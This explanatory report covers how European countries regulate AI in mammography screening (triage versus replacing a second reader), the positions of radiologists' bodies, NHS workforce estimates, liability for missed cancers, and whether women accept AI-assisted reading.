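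In Italy, by contrast, new guidelines suggest using AI to select which mammograms need two readers and which need only one, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The guidelines, which are not binding, also suggest using AI in addition to human double reading, but advise against replacing the second reader with AI altogether. The distinction between triage and replacement partly matches the evidence, since a randomised trial supports triage but none supports replacing a reader. Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian screening group involved, says the time saved could help regions extend screening to women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74.

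Countries also differ in who decides:

- **Germany:** The Federal Joint Committee, which determines what statutory health insurance covers, sets the screening rules. They require two doctors to read each mammogram independently, so a programme can add AI but can't drop a reader. Alexander Katalinic, the senior author of PRAIM, thinks the evidence from PRAIM and MASAI justifies giving up human double reading when AI is used, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*. Of the two, only MASAI tested this.
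- **Sweden:** The regions run health care, and individual hospitals have had considerable freedom. S:t Göran replaced a reader after its own study and risk analysis, and Linköping University Hospital has its own form of triage.
- **Denmark:** The regions run screening within national guidelines. The Capital Region introduced triage in 2021, but the guidelines don't allow AI to replace both readers.
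- **United Kingdom:** The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS, makes recommendations on major changes to screening programmes, according to the *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). A position statement and an evidence review have since replaced that guidance. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2022), in *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, reviewed the evidence for the committee. In May 2023 the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the reviewers, now co-leads the EDITH trial. Two specialists still read each mammogram in routine screening.

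### What the radiologists' organisations say

The European Society of Breast Imaging regards AI as an optional aid. In the society's recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues say radiologists may accept or overrule the AI's findings without giving a reason in their report, because nobody has shown that AI improves long-term outcomes. They still think AI could "at least partly replace one of the readers" in double reading if programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and detected cancers.

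These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a radiologist can ignore an optional aid, but a programme that has replaced a reader with AI depends on the AI's result for every woman. In such a programme, a single radiologist also can't dismiss the AI's flag.

Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has welcomed the EDITH trial with reservations. When the government announced the funding, the college's then president, Katharine Halliday, said that expert clinical oversight was essential and that patients must find AI acceptable (Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*). When recruitment started, her successor, Stephen Harden, said that the trial could free up radiologists' time but "won't be a quick fix" for the shortage (LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). According to the college, more than a fifth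 of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, and their numbers have grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years.

A rough calculation supports Harden's caution. NHS England says AI could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see more patients. At 50 mammograms an hour, a second reading of England's 2.15 million screens takes 43,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for fewer than 30 people. AI might save hundreds of specialists a few hours a week each, but it would not free them to do other work full-time.

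### Who answers for a missed cancer?

Liability for medical mistakes depends mostly on national law, and how courts would treat an AI score is largely untested. A woman who claims negligence generally has to show that the radiologist's work fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that the delayed diagnosis harmed her. Many claims over interval cancers would not meet this test, because the tumour was not obvious on the screening images. The claim is often against the hospital, which is normally liable for its employees' negligence.

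Suppose the AI gives a mammogram a low score, the only radiologist clears it and a visible tumour goes untreated for a year. The radiologist could point to the low score, but this is probably a weak defence if the software is officially just an aid. The hospital might also be at fault if it let an inexperienced radiologist read alone or failed to check the AI after installing a new machine.

The manufacturer could be liable if the software was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. A single missed tumour is unlikely to prove a defect, since every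 reader misses some, but a failure on all images from one type of machine might.

If the AI marks a tumour and the radiologist overrules it, the stored mark would make the mistake look obvious in hindsight. But the London arbitration study showed that overruling the AI is usually right. A court would have to ask whether a competent radiologist would have dismissed that particular mark. If the radiologist gave no reason, as the European Society of Breast Imaging allows, the hospital would have little evidence of why the decision had seemed sensible.

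If no human had read the mammogram, there would be no radiologist's judgement to examine, so the claim would depend on the programme's decision to rely on the AI and on whether the software was defective. The programme would be in a particularly weak position if it had used the software outside its intended purpose.

In Sweden and Denmark, patient insurance can compensate a woman for some avoidable injuries without proof of negligence. She therefore has less need to establish whether the radiologist, the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault, though they may still dispute the cost among themselves.

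### Do women accept it?

When women in the MASAI trial could opt out, fewer than 2 in 1,000 did. This is the best evidence from the studies described here, and it suggests that women will accept AI when a radiologist still reads every mammogram, though some may have stayed in the trial without giving the AI much thought.

EDITH will offer women the same choice on a larger scale, and their invitation letters will include details of the trial. Hannah Maybour of the charity Breast Cancer Now told LBC that AI could reduce the number of specialists needed from two to one if the trial shows it is as safe and effective as current practice. Neither trial can show how many women would accept an all-clear from AI alone, because both keep a human reader for every mammogram.
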